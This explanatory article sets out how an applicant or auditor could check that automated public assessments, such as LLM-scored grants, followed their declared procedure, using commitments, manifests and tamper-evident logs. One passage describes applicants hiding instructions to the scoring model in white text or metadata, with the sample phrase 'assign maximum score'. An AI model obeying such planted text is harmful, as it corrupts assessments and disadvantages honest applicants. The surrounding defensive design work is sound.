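# Checking that an automated government assessment followed its declared procedure

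## What an automated assessment consists of, and what following a declared procedure means

An automated assessment is a score, classification or budget that software wholly or partly produces and a public body uses in a decision about a person or organisation. Governments use software to choose tax returns for audit, settle welfare claims and draw the winners of visa lotteries. Some funding agencies are considering using large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to score grant applications.

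Agencies usually announce something about how they assess people, whether in a statute, a policy or a call for applications. That announcement is the declared procedure. The person assessed receives a letter with a number in it but doesn't see the program run. She can understand and accept the whole procedure and still doubt that the agency applied it to her. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Accountable Algorithms* that openness about a rule does not remove that doubt. Removing it takes evidence about the particular program and the particular run that produced her result.

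### An invented case

Suppose a national agency receives 4,000 applications for research grants. It has announced that a named version of a language model will assess each application once, against version 7 of the agency's rubric (the written criteria and their weights). A programme officer will then read every application that scores within five points of the pass mark of 65 out of 100. One applicant, who has had few earlier grants, scores 61 and is refused. She knows that version 6, last year's rubric, gave twice as much weight to an applicant's track record. The comments in her letter are mostly about her short track record, so she suspects that the agency used version 6.

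The weights alone could decide her case. Suppose the model marked her application on four criteria as follows, and ordinary software then added up the marks:

| Criterion | Mark out of 100 | Weight in version 6 | Weight in version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 70 | 30% | 30% |
| Public benefit | 80 | 20% | 35% |
| Track record | 40 | 30% | 15% |
| Budget | 60 | 20% | 20% |
| Total score | | 61 | 67 |

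With these marks she fails under version 6 and passes under version 7. But lower marks under version 7 could also have produced a 61, and the agency discloses only the total and a few comments, not the marks or the exact weights.

Besides the applicant and the agency, the case involves a model supplier, which provides the model and often runs it on its own computers. An auditor may inspect the system as a whole, and an appeal board may hear the applicant's complaint. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) treats the auditor and the appeal board as a single role, although they need different evidence, since the auditor examines 4,000 assessments and the board only one. The paper gives two reasons why the agency does not publish everything. Applicants who knew the rubric and the model's behavior in detail could tailor their proposals to the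 model instead of proposing better research, and an outside supplier may want to protect its model as commercial property.

### From the submitted file to the decision

The applicant submits a file, probably a PDF. Besides the text visible on the page, it contains much hidden content, such as metadata, comments and earlier revisions. Software converts the file to plain text, and only that text reaches the model.

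Converting a document into text for a model can take several steps. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had language models score 142 fellowship applications from 1994, which the Swedish Medical Research Council had kept as printouts. They scanned the pages and ran text-recognition software, which made many errors in the chemical formulae. They corrected the errors by hand, had a language model translate the Swedish applications into English, checked the translations and left out the figures. An agency that changed any of these steps would give the model a different text to score, even if it kept the same model and rubric.

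A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to estimate which word or fragment of a word is likely to follow the ones before it. It produces an answer by choosing a word or fragment, adding it to the text and estimating again. What it has learned is stored in billions of numbers called parameters, which change with each new version of the model. The agency places the application inside a prompt, which contains the instructions for the model and usually the rubric. Settings control, among other things, how much chance affects each choice. Because of this chance, the same application can get different scores on different runs. Sandström and Thelwall ran each proposal through each model five times and averaged the scores.

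The configuration consists of the model version, rubric, prompt, settings, software and any documents the system looks up. It produces an output, which in the invented case is four marks and some comments. The human step comes next, and with a score of 61, a programme officer should have read the application. The decision is the agency's refusal, which has legal effect, unlike the model's output.

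Checking this chain afterwards requires two tools from cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one comma gives a different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file that matches a given hash. Someone who holds the hash of rubric version 7 can therefore check whether a file the agency hands over later is the same rubric. A digital signature ties a signer to exact content. The signer makes it with a secret key, anyone can check it with the matching public key, and any later change to the content makes the check fail. A signature proves who vouched for a record but not that the record is true, since an agency can sign a false statement. Bicakci's proposal, the attested evaluation bundle, combines the two tools in a signed record that links one submission, one configuration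 and one output.

The applicant may also have two kinds of appeal. In merits review, the reviewer decides what the right decision is and may substitute it for the agency's. In judicial review, a court decides whether the agency acted lawfully and does not score the application itself. Her suspicion that the agency used version 6 might be her whole case in court, but a board with full merits powers could reassess her application under version 7 without finding out which version the agency ran.

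### Followed, correct, fair

People who have lost something through an automated assessment tend to ask all at once whether the agency followed its declared procedure, whether the result was correct, and whether the procedure was fair, but these questions can have different answers.

In January 2016 Arkansas began to use an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled and frail elderly people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many of them immediately lost hours. The Markup (2020) reported that litigation later revealed a mistake by the vendor, which had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy and so lowered the allocation for hundreds of people. The results were therefore wrong even by the standard of the method the state meant to use. A state court then found a separate fault that correcting the code would not have fixed.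 According to Arkansas DHS, the department in charge, the court ruled in May 2018 that the public notice of the new method had not disclosed the nature and significance of the change. The court barred the department from using the method until it had adopted the rule properly.

If the agency in the invented case ran version 6 by mistake, some applicants would have got the same score under version 7. The agency still broke its declared procedure in their cases, though they lost nothing by it. Version 7 may also give a low score to an excellent proposal, even when run exactly as announced.

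In a 2026 study, Sandström and Thelwall measured how closely models' rankings of proposals matched experts' rankings. They used correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The models' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.22 on average. In the 26 cases where two expert panels had scored the same proposal, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62. The models did about as well from a title and summary as from the full text, so the researchers described the scores as guesses from patterns.

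Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tried the same thing on 2,267 recent British proposals. Their best model's scores, averaged over ten differently worded prompts, had a correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score. Given two proposals, the model would pick the one reviewers preferred 57 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Individual reviewers' scores correlated only slightly better with one another (0.24) than with the model's (0.19). Both studies used small and medium-sized models that a funder can run on its own machines, so they don't show how well the strongest models would do.

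This is discouraging for the applicant who scored 61. Even if all her colleagues think the proposal deserved 80, her score is weak evidence that the procedure wasn't followed, because properly run models often produce surprising scores.

The British data also show why the exact configuration matters. In one funding call with 752 proposals, reviewers' scores averaged 4.09 on a six-point scale, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.83. The best model averaged 5.00 with a long version of the instructions, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and 4.71 with a short version. The change of wording therefore moved the average by 0.29, more than the standard deviation under the long version. A shift that affects all proposals equally doesn't matter to a funder that only ranks them, but if there is a fixed pass mark and scores bunch together near it, a small shift moves many applicants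 across it.

### Procedural regularity and the visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, gave the first of the three questions its standard name. Procedural regularity means that an agency makes its decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently in each case. They broke it down into requirements that someone could check:

- The agency used the same rule for every decision.
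- It fixed the rule in full, and recorded it reliably, before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- Where the rule calls for chance, no interested party controls the random values.

They say explicitly that this does not make the rule a good one. A foolish rubric satisfies every item if the agency applies it to all 4,000 applicants alike. The best reason to put so much effort into procedural regularity is that the other questions depend on it. For example, a careful study of bias in rubric version 7 does not help an applicant whom the agency scored with version 6.

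The paper's main example is the US diversity visa lottery. Each year, the State Department offers 50,000 permanent resident visas to people from countries that send few immigrants. Software groups the applicants by region and puts each group in random order. The department takes the number it needs from the top of each list and screens those people for eligibility. Some applicants have suspected the government of favouring people it likes. Winners can face reprisals at home on the assumption that they worked secretly for the United States.

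The lottery for 2012 did go wrong, because of a poorly tested program. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) traces the failure to November 2010, when managers dropped a commercial program that had worked for years and had a contractor write a new one. The contractor tested whether the new program drew the right number of people from each region, but nobody properly tested whether the order was random. It wasn't, and 98 percent of those selected had applied on the first two days. The contractor that ran the old program didn't know about the replacement and was preparing to run the lottery as usual. The office responsible for visas learned of the change only after the failure. The department voided the results and drew again. Some of the people who had lost their places sued, and the D.C. Circuit (2012), a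 federal appeals court, held that no legal theory entitled them to the results of an unlawful lottery.

This failure was easy to spot because hardly anyone would believe that a random draw had landed almost entirely on two days. A program that favoured one applicant in a thousand would not have produced such an obvious pattern.

### Why publishing the code does not settle it

Kroll and colleagues argue that making an agency publish its source code, the instructions that programmers write, is not enough to show whether it followed its procedure. In the visa lottery, for example, the software apparently took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners. An expert could read every line and confirm that the program draws at random, but could not tell whether this year's winners came from it. Publishing the inputs would not solve this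 problem, and it would expose applicants who want to keep their applications private.

This problem also arises outside lotteries. Published code does not show that an agency ran the same code, or any code, to reach its decision. Kroll wrote on a London School of Economics blog that an agency could release all its code and still have decided on a whim. American elections provide a milder example. Many jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before use, but Kroll and colleagues report that officials have often run updated, uncertified versions to get a new function or a bug fix, so the certified code was not the code the machines ran.

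Publishing a program's code helps when the program involves no chance and its inputs are available, because anyone can then run it and compare results, and a mismatch is hard to explain away. Language models fit this description badly. The code that runs one is fairly generic, and the score depends mostly on the parameters, the prompt and the rubric, which suppliers and agencies want to keep private.

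Kroll and colleagues propose that the department design the lottery from the start so that it can be checked. The department would publish a commitment well before the draw. A commitment is a value that binds the department to a program without revealing the program. The department would also generate all the random numbers from one recorded starting value that it could not choose alone.

### What can go wrong

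An agency, its supplier or a single employee can depart from a declared procedure in several ways, most of which can happen by accident.

1. The wrong model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For? (2025)* gives the commercial reasons why a supplier might quietly swap models: a smaller or compressed one costs less to run, and a busy system may send requests to whichever variant is free.
2. The wrong rubric or prompt. This is what the applicant suspects. Someone may have done it on purpose, or an old file may have stayed in a folder.
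3. Altered input. Bicakci describes a submission that someone filters before it reaches the model, removing passages that would have lowered the score. Faulty conversion can damage a text with no one intending it. Applicants can interfere too, by hiding instructions to the model in white text or metadata.
4. Altered output. The model produces 67, and a person or a faulty program records 61.
5. Several runs, with one selected. Where chance affects the score, an official can repeat the assessment until a convenient number appears. Kroll and colleagues note that a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes. Every one of those runs may use the right model, rubric and input.
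6. A human step that did not happen. The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses language models to pick out weak proposals. As Sandström and Thelwall describe its system, the foundation rejects a proposal without full review only if two human experts, after a quick reading, agree with the model. If the experts approve the rejection unread, the model has in effect decided alone, and a perfect record of the computation would not reveal it.

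The applicant cannot tell these failures from one another, or from a 61 produced by the declared procedure. The wrong model is perhaps the hardest for her to detect, because a supplier can substitute it for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests a way to detect substitution from the returned text alone. The method measures how surprising each response would be if the promised model had written it, then counts the outliers among 200 responses. When 10 percent of the responses came from a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings, and the test missed it every time, even with 400 responses. The applicant could not use this method, because she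 has only one response and lacks the copy of the promised model that it requires for comparison.

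## Fixing the procedure before anyone is assessed

The applicant with 61 points suspects that the agency used last year's rubric. Nobody can test that suspicion unless version 7 existed in a fixed form before the agency scored her. Otherwise the agency could write a rubric afterwards to fit whatever score it had given. Her marks on the four criteria were 70, 80, 40 and 60, so their weighted average can be any number from 40 to 80, depending on the weights. A rubric produced only after her complaint could justify a 50 as easily as a 61 or a 67. Even an honest agency would be unable to prove that it hadn't invented the rubric later.

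The weights also need to be fixed before officials read the applications. Otherwise, an official could choose weights that favour one application and then apply them consistently to all 4,000.

### What a declaration has to pin down

Suppose the agency had announced only that "we use AI to assist reviewers". That would be true whichever model and rubric it used, and it would still be true if an official ran each application five times and kept the score he liked. No record could contradict the sentence, so no applicant could ever catch the agency breaking it. A declaration is useful for checking only if some record could prove it false. For the invented agency, that might look like this:

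| Part of the procedure | What the agency declares |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact release, and who runs it |
| Rubric | Version 7, with its four criteria and their weights |
| Prompt | The complete text that the model receives along with the application |
| Settings | One run per application, with a stated amount of randomness |
| Retrieved documents | None, or a dated copy of a listed collection |
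| File conversion | The software and its version, and how it treats figures and hidden text |
| Human role | A programme officer reads every application that scores from 60 to 70 |
| Changes | Who may change any of this, when, and what happens to applications already scored |

Some parts of the procedure are easy to specify badly. Suppliers often let customers request a model by a general name, which the supplier later redirects to a newer release, so an agency that declares only the general name hasn't fixed which release it will use. If the system looks up an applicant's publications on the web, the model may read something different each week unless the agency saves a copy. And a promise that "a human stays in the loop" is much harder to test than a promise that a person will review scores from 60 to 70.

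An agency also can't declare details of its software that the supplier withholds. Coglianese and Lampmann (2021), in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, point out that few agencies have the expertise to build such software, so they often buy it. They argue that procurement officers can write public access to basic information about an algorithm's design into the contract, without waiting for new legislation. For the declaration to be testable, the supplier would also have to identify the exact release and keep it available until the assessment round and any appeals are over.

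### Rules for changing the procedure

Agencies will need to change their systems, if only because software has faults and suppliers retire old models. If the declaration has no rule for changes, the first urgent repair will violate the declaration, and staff will be tempted to make the repair without disclosing it.

For a grant round, the simplest rule is to freeze the whole procedure from when the call opens until the last decision. If a fault forces a change after the agency has scored 1,500 of the 4,000 applications, it should rescore those 1,500. Otherwise two groups compete for the same money under different procedures. Even a small change can matter, as Thelwall and colleagues found when they compared long and short instructions.

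People apply for benefits every day rather than in rounds, so the agency has to declare whether the application date or the decision date determines which rubric applies. If it switches rubrics on 1 July, someone who applied on 30 June and gets an answer on 4 July could otherwise fall under either version. Either date works as long as the agency chooses it beforehand.

Retraining a model also counts as a change. Bicakci suggests that agencies log the cases where human reviewers disagree with the model and use them to test it, but not to retrain it, because a retrained model would no longer be the approved one. After any change, the agency should keep the old version with its start and end dates, because the cases of applicants assessed under that version depend on it.

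### Committing to a rubric without publishing it

An agency that wants to keep its rubric confidential can still fix it in public, by means of a commitment:

C = H(document, r)

Here H is a hash function, r is a long random number, and C is the value the agency publishes. The steps for rubric version 7 are as follows.

1. The agency finishes version 7 and stores the exact file. Saving it again in another format would change the hash, even with every word the same.
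2. A computer draws r, typically 256 random bits, which make a number of about 77 digits. The agency stores r with the file and keeps both secret.
3. The agency feeds the file and r together into the hash function and gets C, usually written as a string of 64 characters.
4. Before the call opens, it publishes C with a date and a label such as "rubric for this year's call".
5. When an auditor or appeal board asks, the agency hands over the file and r. The auditor computes the hash and compares it with C.

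The agency cannot cheat at the last step by handing over version 6, or version 7 with one weight altered, because no r it could supply would make either one match C.

The random number r prevents anyone from finding the secret rubric by guessing. Suppose the agency published a hash of the rubric alone, and an applicant already knew the text except for the four weights, perhaps because last year's version had leaked. If every weight is a multiple of 5 percent and none is zero, there are only 969 ways to divide 100 percent among four criteria. A laptop could hash all 969 possible rubrics and find the match in less than a second. With r included in the hash, she would also have to guess a 77-digit number, which is infeasible.

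A value on the agency's own website proves little about when it was published if the agency can edit the page, so the agency should publish C somewhere outside its control, such as a newspaper or an official gazette. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) presents a more elaborate system for governments that operate under secret rules. It stores commitments on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy, so that no official can backdate an entry. A gazette seems good enough for an agency that commits to one rubric a year.

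An agency could abuse a commitment in two obvious ways. It could publish ten commitments to ten different rubrics and later open the one that suits it, so it should be allowed exactly one for each document and call. It could also say that it has lost r. The auditor can't tell an accident from concealment, so the declaration should state in advance that a commitment the agency fails to open counts against it. Similarly, when a party deliberately lets electronic evidence disappear, an American federal judge may presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party.

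Suppose the invented agency published C in March and refused the applicant in September. The appeal board gets the file and r, finds that they match C, and reads that track record has a weight of 15 percent. The board now knows that version 7 of the rubric existed in March and what it contained. It still needs a record of the applicant's own assessment to connect that rubric to her score of 61.

### The reference manifest and who keeps it

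The rubric is only one part of the configuration. A reference manifest is a signed, dated list of hashes that defines the whole approved configuration. In Bicakci's design, the list covers the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs the model. The agency signs the list when it adopts the policy and puts it in a transparency log, a public record that the agency can add to but cannot delete from without detection. Anyone who later examines an assessment can compare the files with the list, as can secure hardware that measures what it has loaded.

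Those four hashes don't cover everything in the table above. The agency should also list the conversion software, the settings and any retrieved documents. It can include the rule about the programme officer, but a hash only fixes the rule's wording and can't show that anyone read the application. A public manifest also brings back the guessing problem, so the agency should list commitments instead of plain hashes for the rubric and the prompt. Each commitment needs its own r so that the agency can open one without revealing the other.

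If the agency keeps the manifest itself, it has a conflict of interest. After a complaint, an official could replace the entry for version 7 with one for version 6 and sign the list again with last year's date. The signature would still be valid, because it proves who signed the list but not when. Bicakci acknowledges the conflict and would prefer an independent keeper, such as a regulator, an international standards body or a consortium of interested parties, but leaves open how to organise it. Bicakci also suggests using lighter checks for small seed grants and reserving independent custody for large programmes.

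An independent keeper would receive the hashes and commitments, date them and refuse to overwrite them. It would not need to see the rubric. But if a clerk registered the file for version 6 as "version 7", the keeper could not detect the error from the hash, and every later comparison would confirm the wrong rubric. Someone outside the agency therefore has to open the files at least once and check them against the announced policy. A national audit office could probably do both jobs, provided it had no part in designing the system.

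### What public registers contain

Some governments now publish registers of the algorithms they use, and an applicant might look there for her agency's declaration. In Britain, public bodies fill in a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, explaining how a tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions. *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026), an article on an OECD website, reports that the government made this mandatory in 2025 for central departments and arm's-length bodies, which operate at some distance from ministers, and that 125 records had been published. The official *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* lists, among its examples of tools in scope, a score that helps a department decide who is eligible for benefits.

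Coverage is still uneven. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the tools they had identified as in scope by March 2025. This did not include arm's-length bodies, such as UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder of research.

The Dutch register is larger. It held 1,000 algorithms in September 2025, up from 675 in January, according to a junior minister's letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). There is no legal duty to register. Officials had warned in a June 2025 memo (published by the Tweede Kamer, 2025) that a duty would slow the work down and require expensive supervision. The minister decided against one for the time being and asked the government's internal auditors to test the quality and completeness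 of the entries.

These registers usefully tell the public which tools exist, but their entries are probably too coarse for checking an individual case. A British record describes a tool, so one record could cover both version 6 and version 7 of a rubric. The version field on the search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, refers to the reporting standard rather than the tool. In the Netherlands, the tax authority had dealt with 39 algorithms in 35 entries because it grouped some of them, according to a finance ministry letter in the Tweede Kamer's papers. The justice ministry helps its staff write entries at an intermediate reading level, according to another letter to the Tweede Kamer. That suits citizens who want to know what the government is doing, but hashes and prompt texts don't fit into such a description.

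The applicant could use an entry to catch a gross contradiction, such as her agency having registered a different supplier's model, but not to tell whether track record counted for 15 or 30 percent. An agency could provide much of the missing detail with little effort by linking to the dated manifest from its plain-language entry.

### A care formula adopted without notice

Arkansas was sued for failing to announce a procedure properly. Before 2016, nurses used their own judgement to set the hours of home care that disabled people received, and had done so for about 17 years, according to the case-law website midpage (2017). A new formula then sorted people into tiers with fixed hours. In January 2017 seven of the recipients sued. According to Arkansas DHS, they complained that the department had not given enough detail about the formula when it adopted the rule. They alleged that the switch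 had cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to the case summary in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The department replied, in midpage's summary, that it had substantially complied with the notice requirement and that the beneficiaries had known about the change anyway.

A judge temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven and cutting their hours, and the state Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. The judge's final ruling in May 2018 extended the ban to all recipients.

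The formula was back in use within days. The department proposed an emergency rule allowing it, and a legislative committee approved the rule the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The judge held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned that finding 5–2. The majority concluded that adopting the emergency rule had put the department in compliance, the newspaper reported. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the department later issued a new rule through the proper process, the judge lifted the ban, and the Supreme Court dismissed the rest of the appeal as moot in 2019.

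The duty to give notice thus did not require Arkansas to choose a better formula, and the state quickly met that duty with an emergency rule. But notice in 2015 would have let people object before they lost care. It would also have given them a published method to compare with the vendor's program, whose errors emerged only in litigation. The grant applicant, by contrast, thinks her agency announced one rubric and used another. Whether a court would hold the agency to its announcement is a separate legal question.

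### Whether a rubric may stay secret

An agency running a competition has a better argument for secrecy than a benefits office does. Bicakci worries that applicants would write for the model, which would be an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops working well once people aim at it. There is some reason for this worry, because if models guess from patterns in the text, as Sandström and Thelwall concluded, a skilled author could imitate those patterns without improving the research.

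Publishing a criterion does more harm when applicants can easily game it. If an applicant learns that the model gives higher scores for certain phrases in the opening paragraph, she can cheat by adding them. Learning that her track record counts for 15 percent doesn't help her cheat, because she can't build one up in the month before the deadline.

Secrecy also protects the agency less than it seems to, and it doesn't affect all applicants equally. Bicakci concedes that people who see enough results can still infer something about the scoring. A university that submits 200 applications a year can compare its scores and learn what works, while an applicant with few earlier grants has only one letter to learn from. If the agency names a model that is sold to the public, anyone with some money and patience can also test drafts on it using a guessed rubric.

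The other side holds that nobody should be judged by rules they cannot read, even if the agency applies them faithfully. Goldwasser and Park begin by quoting a Kafka narrator who is convinced that the nobles administer their secret laws scrupulously, but still finds it "an extremely painful thing" to live under them. Cryptography could prove that the nobles follow their laws, but the laws would still be secret. Likewise, if the grant applicant learns in September that public benefit counted for 35 percent, she can check her score, but it is too late to spend more pages on public benefit, as she could have done in March.

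In 2022 the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled on the secrecy of a different algorithm, which the state's unemployment agency had used to screen claims during the pandemic. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *IMPORTANT UPDATE* (2022) describes thousands of claims wrongly flagged and benefits delayed by six months to more than a year. When the lawyers asked for information about the algorithm, the agency refused, citing an exemption in the state's freedom of information law for competitors and bidders. The court ordered disclosure. In the passage that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quoted, it held that people who apply for unemployment benefits are not competitors or bidders, and that only the legislature could create a new exemption for fraud factors. That reasoning helps benefit claimants, but it might not help a grant applicant, who is competing with 3,999 others.

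One compromise is for the agency to publish the criteria and weights but not the prompt. Applicants would then know what counts, and an applicant who obtained her four marks could work out her own score. But a prompt can undermine the rubric. An instruction to "be sceptical of applicants without earlier grants" would bring back much of version 6, even though the published weight for track record stayed at 15 percent. The agency should therefore commit to the prompt before the call opens and show it to the appeal board when someone complains.

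Alternatively, the agency could commit to everything and publish it after the round closes. This prevents the agency from switching procedures later and applicants from gaming the current round. But next year's applicants will read the documents too, so the agency must either write a substantially new rubric each year or accept that the rubric stays secret for only one round. The agency also has to publish the documents early enough to be useful. If applicants have 30 days to appeal, for example, they can't use a rubric published a year later.

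A third option is to show the rubric only to an auditor or appeal board. This protects best against gaming, but applicants must trust someone else's reading of the rubric, and it does not answer the objection to unpublished rules.

For grants, the first compromise looks best, with the prompt published once the agency stops using it. Applicants need the criteria and weights to write a good proposal, and these are fairly hard to exploit. The case for secrecy is much weaker for ordinary benefits, because a claimant who learns the conditions and shows that she meets them is doing what the law intends.

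Fraud checks are harder. The Dutch central government has promised that by the end of 2026 it will register its risk-selection algorithms, which pick out people for closer inspection. But agencies may leave out selection criteria that fraudsters could misuse, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). Someone selected by such a system can't compare her case with criteria she isn't allowed to see. A commitment that an independent auditor can open would at least stop the agency from rewriting those criteria after she complains.

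## The record kept for each case

Suppose the appeal board hears the applicant's case two years after her refusal, when the programme officer has changed jobs and the supplier has withdrawn the model. The board has the rubric that the agency committed to in March, but it must still determine whether that rubric produced her score of 61. To do that, it depends on the case record, which is whatever the agency stored about her assessment at the time.

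In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) based their account of such records on English administrative law, which governs how public bodies reach decisions. A court can usually review a decision without understanding how a model works internally, by examining the model's inputs and outputs and what the official did with the outputs. For each case, the researchers recommend recording the inputs and outputs, what the software showed its users, version numbers and times. They also insist that the record cover what actually happened, because daily practice tends to depart from the manual.

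For each case, the software should hash the rubric file when sending it to the model and store that hash in the record. A version label copied from a settings file can be wrong. If someone entered "rubric version 7" in the settings but left last year's version 6 in the folder, all 4,000 records would name version 7 even though the model received version 6.

### What a stranger would need

| What the agency stores | What the board can do with it two years later |
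|---|---|
| The file as it arrived, and its hash | Confirm that this is the proposal she submitted |
| The text the model received, and a list of what the conversion removed | Find missing passages or hidden instructions |
| Hashes of the rubric, prompt and software at the moment of the run | Compare them with the reference manifest in force that day |
| The model release that the supplier reported, and all settings | Attempt a re-run |
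| The complete output, with all four marks | Redo the sum |
| Every run, numbered, with start and end times | See whether anyone chose among several scores |
| What the programme officer saw, changed and signed, and when | Judge whether a person reviewed the case |
| The decision letter and its date | Check that the review came before the decision |

The second row follows Bicakci's design, which hashes the original file and the cleaned text separately and keeps a report of anything suspicious in the file, such as invisible characters or the phrase "assign maximum score". The agency must also keep the text itself, because the board can't recover it from a hash.

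The complete output may be the easiest evidence in the table to use. Marks of 70, 80, 40 and 60 give a weighted total of 67 under version 7, so a stored total of 61 would show, without a re-run, that the wrong weights were applied. If the record holds lower marks that give 61 under version 7, the board has to look further, because the old rubric might have been in the prompt and could have lowered the marks themselves.

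Agencies are most likely to leave discarded runs out of the record. If the software creates a record only when someone accepts a score, an official can look at a result, cancel it and try again without the first run being recorded. The software should therefore open a numbered record before it sends each request. The supplier's bill provides a rough check from outside the agency. With 4,000 applications and one run each, the bill should show about 4,000 requests plus a few failures. If it shows 4,600, the other 600 need an explanation.

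Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, because it takes up storage and reviewers can't find what they need. Storage is hardly a problem for a grant agency, since at 5 megabytes per application the whole round takes up 20 gigabytes. But an appeal board could still struggle to find what it needs in raw system logs, so each record needs a readable summary on top. Cobbe and colleagues also point out that a partial record can direct suspicion at the wrong part of the process. For example, a board that had only the model's output might blame the model for a paragraph that the file conversion had lost.

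### Testing the claim that a human decides

The agency promised that a programme officer would read every application scoring from 60 to 70. A signature on each file is weak evidence that he did, because he could sign 600 files in an afternoon. A record of how long he had each application open and which scores he changed is more informative. Suppose the records show that he had 600 applications open for an average of 50 seconds each and changed two scores. If each application runs to 15 pages, he would have had to read 9,000 pages in about eight hours and twenty minutes.

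Short times are better evidence than long ones. Nobody reads 15 pages in 50 seconds, but an officer may have been at lunch for most of the 40 minutes a file stayed open. Officers who know about the timer can also leave files open on purpose.

The override rate, the share of cases in which the person departs from the software's result, is harder to interpret. For grants, a low rate is weak evidence that the model scores well, because Thelwall and colleagues found that even two human reviewers of the same proposal agreed only slightly. An officer who formed his own view of 600 proposals would probably disagree with the model far more than twice. But he might have thought his job was to catch gross errors, so the record should include his instructions and whether he saw the score before he read the proposal. A high rate doesn't prove that he took care either, since he could be adding five points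 for every applicant from a university he likes. The agency should make him give a reason for each change.

Averages can also hide two different procedures. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives an example from recruitment in which a hiring manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. An auditor should therefore calculate times and override rates separately for refused and funded applications.

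Whether an officer reviewed the case before the decision took effect matters legally, because European data protection law has special rules for decisions made by software alone. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, quotes EU guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's result without influencing it. Draft British guidance, as summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, calls for a trained reviewer who can change the outcome and who looks at the case before the decision takes effect. The last condition can be checked in seconds by comparing the times of the officer's signature and the letter.

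The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a checklist on human intervention that calls for clearly defined and properly documented oversight (EDPS (2026)). According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist also covers logs, performance indicators and the operator's authority to override the system. The firm observes that organisations often promise a person "in the loop" and then give that person little time, information or power. Review times and override rates would reveal a shortage of time fairly well, but they would not show that a manager had told the officer to leave the scores alone.

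### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

An official might be tempted to edit the record after a complaint. The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. But an official can still remove entries from the end without causing a mismatch. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that view a user's screen, uses such a chain, and its check accepts a shortened log and even an empty one.

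A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, condenses the whole log into a single hash that the agency can deposit elsewhere. For 4,000 case records it works like this:

1. The software hashes each record, which gives 4,000 hashes.
2. It joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 2,000.
3. It repeats the step, moving any unpaired hash up unchanged. The number falls to 1,000, 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.
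4. The agency signs the last hash, the root, and sends it to an independent keeper.

There are twelve rounds of pairing, so proving that the applicant's record is in the log takes at most 12 hashes. The agency gives the board her record and the partner hash from each round. The board hashes her record, combines the result with the first partner hash, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining partner. If the final hash matches the root that the keeper holds, her record was in the log in exactly this form when the agency deposited the root. The proof is less than 400 bytes and does not disclose the other 3,999 applications. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that even a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

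The log has to grow during the round, so the agency deposits a new root every day. Certificate Transparency, the public system for spotting wrongly issued website certificates, uses the same structure, a Merkle tree. Laurie explains in a draft of its standard that the tree can also prove that today's log contains everything in an earlier version. A log whose old entries have been removed or edited will fail that check.

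As with the reference manifest, someone other than the agency has to keep the case records, and the same body could hold both. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises the same concern about Amazon's cloud logs, whose integrity checks require users to trust Amazon even in a dispute with it. Another option is to buy timestamps from an officially qualified provider, as *Mandato* (2026) proposes for logs of AI agents' actions. Under EU law, these timestamps carry a presumption of integrity.

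A Merkle tree can't reveal an event that nobody logged. An official could run the application five times on a separate account and enter only the lowest score, and every proof would still succeed. Gaps can also arise by accident if a computer crashes after the model answers but before the software saves the record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) addresses this by issuing durable receipts for recorded decisions. An agency could go further and have its software withhold each score from staff until the record is safely stored. To guard against deliberate omissions, the agency needs evidence from outsiders, such as the supplier's bill or something the applicant holds.

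### The applicant's receipt

When the applicant uploads her proposal, the agency should send her a signed receipt with the hash of her file, the date and time, and the day by which her submission will appear in the log. Sending the receipt costs almost nothing. She needs to keep it and the exact file she uploaded.

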